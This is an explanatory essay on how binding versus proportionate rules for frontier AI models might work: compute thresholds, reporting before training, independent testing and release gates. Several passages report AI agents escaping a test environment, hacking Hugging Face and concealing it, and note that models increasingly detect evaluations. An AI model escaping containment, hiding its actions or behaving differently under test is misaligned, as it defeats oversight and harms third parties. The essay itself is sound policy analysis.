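# Mandatory reporting before training and independent safety testing for powerful AI models: binding rules and proportionate approaches

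## How powerful models are made and where the law could step in

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is created. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and are known as frontier developers. Governments disagree about what these companies should have to do before a model comes into use. One camp wants binding rules that require developers to notify the state before a large training run and to have outsiders test the model's safety before release. The other prefers what it calls a proportionate approach, in which developers publish their safety practices, work with government testers voluntarily, and take on heavier duties only as evidence of risk grows.

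Each of these duties attaches to a particular moment in the making of a model, so it helps to know how the making goes.

### From reserved chips to a released model

Work on a frontier model starts with money, data and chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer gathers and cleans its training data and secures tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, owned or rented. A law could require a report at this point, before training begins. Inspectors would have no model to test yet, but the developer's plan is enough to calculate the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations the training will take, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

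A developer can estimate the compute a training run will use by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each chip performs per second, and then by the number of seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days perform 10<sup>5</sup> × 4×10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8×10<sup>6</sup> operations, or about 3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Because the developer knows all three numbers roughly when it reserves the chips, a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply) can trigger a notice months before the model exists.

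One reason for the state to step in before development is that a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it, whatever the company meant to do with it. For this reason, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices for companies, recommended risk assessments before development as well as before deployment.

Training then begins with a long general phase called pre-training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model along the way, so a law could require them to run safety evaluations on these copies at fixed intervals and tell the regulator if a dangerous ability appears sooner than predicted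 in the plan. The UK document suggested a similar approach, with cautious "buffer" thresholds that would prompt action before a model reached the level of real concern.

The general phase produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. In the later refinement, or post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, alternating between training and tests until the model behaves as specified. Refinement needs less computing than the general phase but much more human labour. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from size alone. Refinement can also be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models on the outputs of a stronger one for about $10,000. A report that describes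 only the chips and the general phase can therefore leave out much of what makes the model powerful, unless the law also requires the developer to update it.

A company's own staff often use a model before the public does, a stage known as internal deployment. Models can also cause harm during a developer's own testing. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, recounts how AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. A rule that applied only at release would miss harm of this kind from an unreleased model. A law could instead require developers to test a model before using it internally, and to keep it contained during testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the House of Commons' cross-party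 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

Developers evaluate safety throughout this process, but mostly in the weeks before release. A safety evaluation is any test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether a user can get it to answer requests it normally refuses. The results are often not a clear pass or fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A law can require independent testing at this stage, by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls. It can also add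 a release gate, which bars release until the model has met a stated condition, such as passing a test.

The importance of a check before release depends on how the model is released. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so they can withdraw it later. In June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the order in practice forced the company to revoke public access altogether. If a model's weights are open, anyone can download and keep them, and no later order can recall every copy, so a regulator's last chance to act decisively is before release.

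Developers go on refining models after release and connecting them to new software, and a model that was harmless in a chat window may not be harmless with control of a computer. The UK document proposed fresh risk assessments after substantial changes of this sort, including access to new tools. The law could also require developers to report incidents at this stage. In the American laws and bills that Bullock discusses, such incidents include the theft of a model's weights and behaviour by a model that points towards catastrophic risk.

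### From voluntary pledge to licence

A government can choose which of these duties to impose and how strictly to enforce them, if at all. The table lists the main regimes from lightest to heaviest.

| Regime | What the developer must do | Who can keep the model from release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep its own promises, with no legal penalty for breaking them | The developer |
| Disclosure law | Publish its safety framework and test results; report incidents | The developer |
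| Mandatory audit | Let an outside auditor assess its safety practices | The developer |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Give outside testers access to the model | The developer, with the government aware of the results |
| Release gate | Meet a stated condition before release | The government, or a private body it has approved |
| Licence to train | Get permission before the training run starts | The government, before the model exists |

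Real arrangements fit these rows only loosely. The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is at the light end. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that it provides for independent audits and internal controls but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

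A disclosure law, such as California's, makes only publication legally binding. Bullock's example of its limits is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. An audit is meant to fix this by having someone outside the company judge whether the practices are adequate. But audits can fail too, because under the audit law Illinois has passed, the developer pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

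Unlike an audit, which examines the company, testing examines the model. The right to test a model is separate from the power to stop its deployment, and the Commons committee listed these as two gaps in the UK government's powers. The government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. Parliament could grant access but leave the release decision to the developer. If testing then showed that a model was dangerous, the government could warn people or publicly press the company, but it could not prevent the release.

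A release gate gives officials the final decision on whether a model is released, and what happens if they do nothing matters as much as the power itself. Under a power to block, a model can be released unless an official acts, whereas an approval rule holds it back until an official acts, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays every release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills before the US Congress that differ roughly along this line. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every covered release. On their account, none of the three would create a full licence to train. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest, since it would let a federal agency make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

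A country's statutes do not always show where it sits on this range. Duball describes the American system as self-regulatory, while Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. There is evidence for both descriptions. The September accord has no enforcement behind it, but the June order against Fable 5 amounted, in Bullock's view, to a licensing regime that appeared overnight, with no due process for the company. Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have good reason to treat a government request as more than voluntary. Outsiders have trouble judging how demanding the arrangement is because the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, drawn up under an executive order of 2 June, was still unpublished in September. That month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of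 WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

### "Binding" and "proportionate"

A rule can be both binding and proportionate, though public debate tends to treat the two as rivals. It is binding if the state can enforce it and proportionate if its burden suits its purpose. California's disclosure law is binding, and Bullock also calls it light-touch by design. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which Rough quotes, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, so the rules would be enforceable but narrow in scope. A requirement that five companies file a one-page notice or be fined would be as binding as a licence and far less of a burden.

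Part of the confusion comes from the word "proportionate", which has a legal meaning and a looser political one. In law, proportionality is a test courts apply to government actions. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limits the Union's measures to what its objectives require, and British judges apply a similar test in human rights cases, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The wording varies, but once a government has shown a legitimate aim, judges ask whether the measure is suitable (it helps achieve the aim) and necessary (no milder measure would work as well), and whether its benefits justify the burden on the people it restricts.

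A release gate shows how the test works. Its suitability depends on whether safety evaluations detect danger, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. This weakens the case for a gate but doesn't defeat it, because a suitable measure need not be foolproof. To show necessity, the government would have to explain why a disclosure law or an audit would not protect people equally well, and a framework as thin as xAI's would support that argument. The final step is to weigh the burden of a delay on the developer and its customers against the harm the gate might prevent. A report before training is easier to justify under the same test, since the developer already holds most of the information in it. Its weak point is suitability, because it does little good if no official can act on it or if the decisive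 gains come later, in refinement.

"Proportionate" has a looser meaning in policy documents than in law. The UK's 2023 menu of practices said that innovation must not be "stifled" and that policies must *therefore* be proportionate, and it called its own approach "proportionate and pro-innovation". The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* applied the same outlook to the whole economy, leaving existing regulators to interpret five broad principles in their own sectors. In this sense, "proportionate" expresses a preference for starting with the least burdensome measure that seems adequate. It gives judges no test to apply, and in practice it is nearly always used to argue for less regulation. Legal proportionality has no such bias. A heavy duty can pass the legal test if the danger is grave and nothing milder works, while a light duty that achieves nothing fails at the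 first step.

### The position in December 2026

The United States has state laws, the September accord and several bills in Congress, but no federal statute on frontier models. The European Union has gone furthest in legislation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can enforce those duties, but developers do not need its approval before each release. The United Kingdom promised binding rules in 2024 but has not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with developers' consent, and ministers have not settled on an approach. In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.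 In early December, however, the business secretary rejected a national AI law because Britain might lose access to the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

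## The argument for binding duties and the argument for lighter rules

Both sides want some rules for frontier AI. Each argues from a few premises, and a reader can accept most of them and still reject its conclusion.

### The case for binding duties

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for binding duties. The white paper had 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim in it. It describes three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft.

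1. When a frontier model causes serious harm, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.
2. Developers know far more about their models than the public or the government does.
3. Competition punishes a developer that delays a release in order to test.
4. Some harms are irreversible.
5. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

Therefore the state should set safety duties for frontier developers and enforce them before release as well as after.

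If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, a cost to outsiders that economists call an externality. The developer therefore has less reason to pay for prevention than they would like. But companies also suffer when their products hurt people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product and the maker's reputation suffers at once. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the products cause and market pressure has achieved much less. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model looks more like social media, because an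 attacker can combine many innocent-looking requests and investigators may never learn which company's model made the attack possible.

A developer sees its model's test results and failures months before any outsider does. Yet Anderljung and colleagues show that developers often don't know what their own models can do. For example, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A duty to disclose does little when the developer itself lacks the knowledge. A duty to test helps more, because testing produces knowledge that nobody had before. Still, the knowledge gap between developers and outsiders doesn't justify a government veto. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing among the measures that both camps already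 support.

Competition is a stronger reason to make testing compulsory. If two developers have equally good models that each need eight weeks of safety tests, and only one runs them, the other has the market to itself for eight weeks. Each therefore gains by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. Unlike a promise by one company, a rule that binds both can solve this problem, because neither then falls behind the other by testing.

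Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the same pressure operates between countries. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations because the damage from a careless reactor falls mainly on the country that runs it. But their argument concerns accidents in the use of AI. It is weaker for accidents during development, which can harm other companies, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

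The reason to act before a model is released is that release cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such cases weaken the case for binding rules. If competitors and open-weight developers match the best models within months, a government that holds back a model gains a few months at most, and it would need ever harsher controls to gain more. This is a good argument against trying to contain a capability forever, but a poor one against a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it to repair vulnerable software or tighten the screening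 of DNA orders.

The remaining premise is that voluntary promises are weak. It requires only that companies could break their word when keeping it became expensive, not that they have done so. Legislatures change their minds too, and most of the main provisions of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to the libertarian Cato Institute. But a legislature repeals a law in public and by a vote, while a company's managers can drop a promise in a private meeting.

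The premises support some duties better than others, and Anderljung and colleagues graded their proposals accordingly. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator enforcement powers. They would require licences only where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. In 2023, they thought licensing existing models might be excessive.

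By September 2026, many campaigners believed that the evidence had arrived. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group known as ARI, joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, and concluded that the most advanced systems now pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked the Senate for three things:

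- safety standards that the government, not the companies, would set and enforce;
- mandatory independent evaluation of models before both internal and public deployment;
- a federal minimum that left states free to go further.

The incidents involved unreleased models, so they are strong evidence for the demand about internal deployment. They are weaker evidence of existential risk, which depends on how much more capable and harder to control later models become. The letter's signatories argue that the government should write the rules because companies "cannot be trusted" to do so. That conclusion follows only if the government would write better rules, which supporters of lighter rules doubt.

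### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of a proportionate approach also have five main premises.

1. Nobody yet knows which safety standards work.
2. Rules written early harden around the technology of the day.
3. Existing law and the threat of lawsuits already deter careless developers.
4. Defences spread through society do more good than controls on models.
5. Regulators make mistakes, and the companies they oversee can capture them.

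Therefore governments should begin with disclosure, liability and stronger defences, and should control models directly only if these prove inadequate.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the theory for lighter rules. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades, because businesses and institutions take that long to reorganise around a new technology. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same category as electricity and the internet. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

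Even supporters of binding duties admit that the science of safety standards is immature. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposes mandatory duties, concedes that a mature ecosystem of independent evaluators does not exist. Requiring a bad test may be worse than requiring none, because companies will pass it and the public will relax. But a law can make developers test and report without setting a pass mark. Anthropic suggests that developers should engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, and that the evaluator should publish any disagreement with the developer's account of the risks. Regulators would then learn which tests are informative by watching people use them. A rule that models must pass a test before release is harder to defend while the science is immature, because somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

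Rules can also stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk", although the work in those fields ranges from deciding a person's claim to converting scanned pages into text. A frontier law that ignored refinement could become outdated in the same way. The usual remedy is an expiry date or regular reviews, and Anthropic wants an agency to reconsider at least once a year which developers the law covers. The Cato Institute likes much of the Obernolte–Trahan draft but names the three-year expiry as perhaps its greatest concern, because a political shift could end the whole system. A law that legislators can easily revise is harder for companies to plan around, and careful drafting cannot remove that tension. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat it as a reason to avoid regulating, and say that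 their examples show only a need for "nuance and flexibility".

Two arguments appeal to existing law. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors, such as medical devices, already have strict rules that apply whether or not a product contains AI. The Cato Institute argues that if developers must publish their safety plans and test results, officials can use those records after an accident to judge whether a company was negligent or merely unlucky. In the meantime, the company may manage its risks as it sees fit.

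Liability works well for harms that are frequent, moderate and easy to trace, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model contributes to $500 billion of damage and its developer can pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. Even if the plaintiffs prove their whole case and the court awards full damages, the company bears only a tenth of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. In practice, the plaintiffs may be unable to prove their case, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list uncertainty about causes among the limits of liability. Compulsory insurance could raise the sum available, but it is also a binding duty.

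The most original of the five arguments is that defences elsewhere in society protect people better than controls on models. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudster who wants a persuasive email. The model has no way to distinguish marketing from theft, so a developer that trains it to refuse will either block honest users or miss the fraud. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff protect people whichever model the fraudster uses, and even if he uses none. In biology the equivalents are checks on orders for synthetic DNA and controls on dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found weaknesses on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own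 systems than attackers had. Controls on models, by contrast, depend on a single chokepoint, so they fail at once if someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

Relying on resilience instead of duties on developers has two difficulties. The first is that defences take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now, and that governments have been slow to invest in protecting them. Anthropic similarly says that stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Attackers do not have to wait for these defences, so a rule that delays a dangerous model may be most useful while the defences are being built. The second difficulty is that governments can do both. Anthropic proposes duties on developers and public spending on resilience, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA screening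 alongside regulation of models.

The other difficulty concerns models that misbehave without a criminal's help. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer never intended, with disastrous results) a speculative risk. They expect organisations to try out an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and so to weed out unreliable systems. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in their developer's hands, so customers had no chance to weed them out. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it counts against the idea that the danger begins when organisations adopt a system.

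A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual effects so far do not show that later effects will be gradual. But the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions in favor of resilience may be right even if AI is not a normal technology, because a dangerous technology makes it more important not to slow down the defenders.

Finally, governments make mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some, and proposed that companies build in secret access for officials. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. A subtler danger is that companies could capture their regulator, which would need people who understand frontier models. Most such people work for the companies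 that make the models or may do so soon. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's disclosure law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. A regulator would be hiring from the same small pool, though these moves are no sign of bias in the report. Anderljung and colleagues suggested cooling-off periods for departing officials and acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies.

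Supporters of binding duties can fairly reply that the absence of a statute did not protect Anthropic from arbitrary power in the order against Fable 5. The legal research group LawAI treats the episode as a reason for Congress to legislate urgently, and even the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, would prefer fixed requirements to improvised ones. Anthropic suggests that a statute could require the agency to go to court to impose a penalty, act only on listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. However, a new law would not cancel the old export-control powers unless Congress wrote that into it.

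Kapoor and Narayanan judge how drastic a measure is by asking whether it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, whether it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and whether officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. The Fable 5 order meets all three criteria. A release gate that Congress had debated and passed would meet only the first two, so by their measure it would be the milder intervention.

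### The evidence dilemma

A problem of timing, which Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, underlies many of these exchanges. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Every new technology poses some version of this dilemma, but it is more acute for frontier AI because the convincing evidence of danger could be a disaster.

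A small calculation shows why both camps can appeal to the dilemma. Let *p* be the chance of a severe harm during the years a government might spend waiting, *H* the size of that harm, *e* the share of it that an early rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting early, including the cost of getting the rule wrong. Acting early is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm and a rule costing $2 billion would prevent a fifth of it, the rule pays for itself when the chance of disaster, *p*, exceeds 1%. By this reasoning, someone who puts *p* at 5% should legislate now, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should wait. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy because nobody has a sound basis for estimating *p*. Insurers can count past car crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by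 a factor of ten or more. The rule's effectiveness, *e*, and its cost, *C*, are hardly easier to estimate, since *e* depends on whether tests detect danger and *C* on how badly a legislature might botch the rule.

Because so little is settled, each side stresses the error it fears more. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". Supporters of lighter rules reply that precaution needs a stronger justification than usual, because it restricts people who have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the same principle can also support binding rules, because a state that lets a company release a dangerous model exposes its citizens to a risk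 that many of them could reasonably reject.

One option is to adopt measures that make sense whichever side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour three such measures, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency, because they reduce the uncertainty. Singer and colleagues see a similar approach in California's disclosure law, which they call "trust but verify" because public bodies are meant to check what the companies publish. The policy essay *Radical Optionality* puts more weight on the state's own expertise. It argues that governments should build expert institutions before they know exactly how they will use them, because transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, nobody knows what form it will take, and governments will have to oversee it somehow.

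This is the most persuasive answer to the dilemma, but it assumes that useful warnings will come before the worst harm and leave enough time to act. It also requires legislators to decide in advance what evidence would justify heavier duties, because otherwise opponents of those duties can always ask for more evidence. A government could do this by passing the heavier duties now and specifying in the law which findings would bring them into force. Lighter measures would still come first, and the country would avoid a new political battle during an emergency.

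### Developers that ask for binding rules

Frontier developers have changed their public position more than once. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. By the middle of 2026 they were asking for regulation again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that transparency laws were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fell short of high safety standards. President Trump had just signed an order that asked only for voluntary access to models before release (Quartz, 2026).

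In October Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model it found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, with common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. The duties would depend on what a model can do and would apply to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier, not to startups. He also wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and to give prompt written notice to anyone whose protected systems a model had broken into and tampered with. His text is less clear on whether the government should be able to stop a release.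 *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the company's demands. Lehane describes such a requirement as one OpenAI had adopted for its own Astra model, and calls in general terms for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Stanciuc remarks that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large developers may want rules that they can afford and their rivals cannot, or a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. The details of the proposals allow a rough test of both suspicions.

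Anthropic's proposal would spare startups the cost of compliance. It would cover only companies that use a great deal of training compute and also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A mid-sized challenger that crossed those thresholds, though, would take on the full burden with less revenue to spread it over than the leaders have. The leaders already do much of what they propose, so a law would cost them little extra. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern in the American states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed.

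OpenAI and Anthropic differ on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. OpenAI's *Frontier safety blueprint*, which preceded Lehane's request, called on Congress to build a durable federal framework on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of that plan, found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors the system would depend on. This is what one would expect from a company that mainly wanted relief from state laws. Anthropic says that Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the measures in Anthropic's own framework, and that compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to shield itself would be unlikely to give up that protection, although it is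 convenient for Anthropic to make its own proposals the standard.

Some of OpenAI's conduct also fits the suspicion poorly. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that the company's support for an Illinois bill requiring outside audits pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a frequent critic. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, though Lehane admitted that it had declined to back some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. The evidence on motive is therefore mixed, and it raises more doubts about OpenAI's position on preemption than about anything in Anthropic's framework.

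A rule can profit a company and still protect the public, so motive matters less than it may seem. It mainly helps legislators decide which clauses to read most closely. The companies' changes of position are more informative, because companies that wanted regulation in 2023, growth in 2025 and regulation again in 2026 could change course once more, and the lack of urgency in Washington gives them time to do so. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to respond when executives renewed their appeals in September. Critics raised the familiar objections that regulation would hurt innovation and competition with China, which Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, presented alongside the companies' warnings.

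## Which models and companies the duties would cover

Legislators must specify which developers a law on frontier models binds, but they cannot measure danger directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, treats thresholds for coverage as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Because risk rises gradually, any sharp threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

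### Why most laws count computation

Most laws on frontier models use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its non-binding interpretation of the AI Act, use compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but found no better one.

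The bigger advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before there is a model to test. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a training run starts, and the duty to notify can arise before the run ends.

A compute threshold also spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A start-up that adapts someone else's model can usually tell easily that it is far below the threshold. If a law instead covered every model "capable of serious harm", thousands of developers would have to run tests to learn whether it applied to them. But the number of covered companies will stay small only if the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper, and the paper assumed that the threshold would rise.

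### How to estimate a model's training compute

A developer can estimate compute from its chips, as in the earlier example of 100,000 processors running for 90 days, or from the design of the model. For a "dense" language model, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a short word or part of a longer one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

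Two cases show how the estimate works:

- A model with 200 billion parameters learns from 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 2×10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5×10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the European Union's line of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the 10<sup>26</sup> used in American laws.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2×10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is above both lines.

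Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used only 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 6×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a twentieth of the figure for a dense model of the same size and below both thresholds. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

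The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but a developer that reports 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could have used nearly 1.2×10<sup>25</sup>, which is over it. The rules on which compute to include can matter more. Developers must count the compute used to refine the model and to generate private training data. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which a smaller one learned.

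### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer can contest the classification; the Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | The heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted |
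| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10<sup>26</sup> or more | How advanced the system is and how widely its risks reach | In force |
| US Senate, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | None | Proposed |

Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the Illinois, California and New York laws as substantially identical. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations before any of the three state laws did.

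The European threshold is lower but less rigid. A model above 10<sup>25</sup> is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Its developer can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but bears the burden of proof and must follow the rules while the Commission decides. The developer cannot cite good safeguards as a reason for exemption, because the classification concerns what the model could do without them. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its abilities or reach are equivalent.

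California uses compute to define a frontier developer and revenue to decide how much that developer must do. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. A company with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties if it trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law also covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to use that much compute, so it can apply before the model is finished. Even so, Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

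Governments also differ in how easily they can change the threshold. *Article 51* of the EU Act, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary, without a new law. California's technology department can recommend changes, but the legislature decides. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Requiring legislative approval protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but it could leave an obsolete threshold in place for years.

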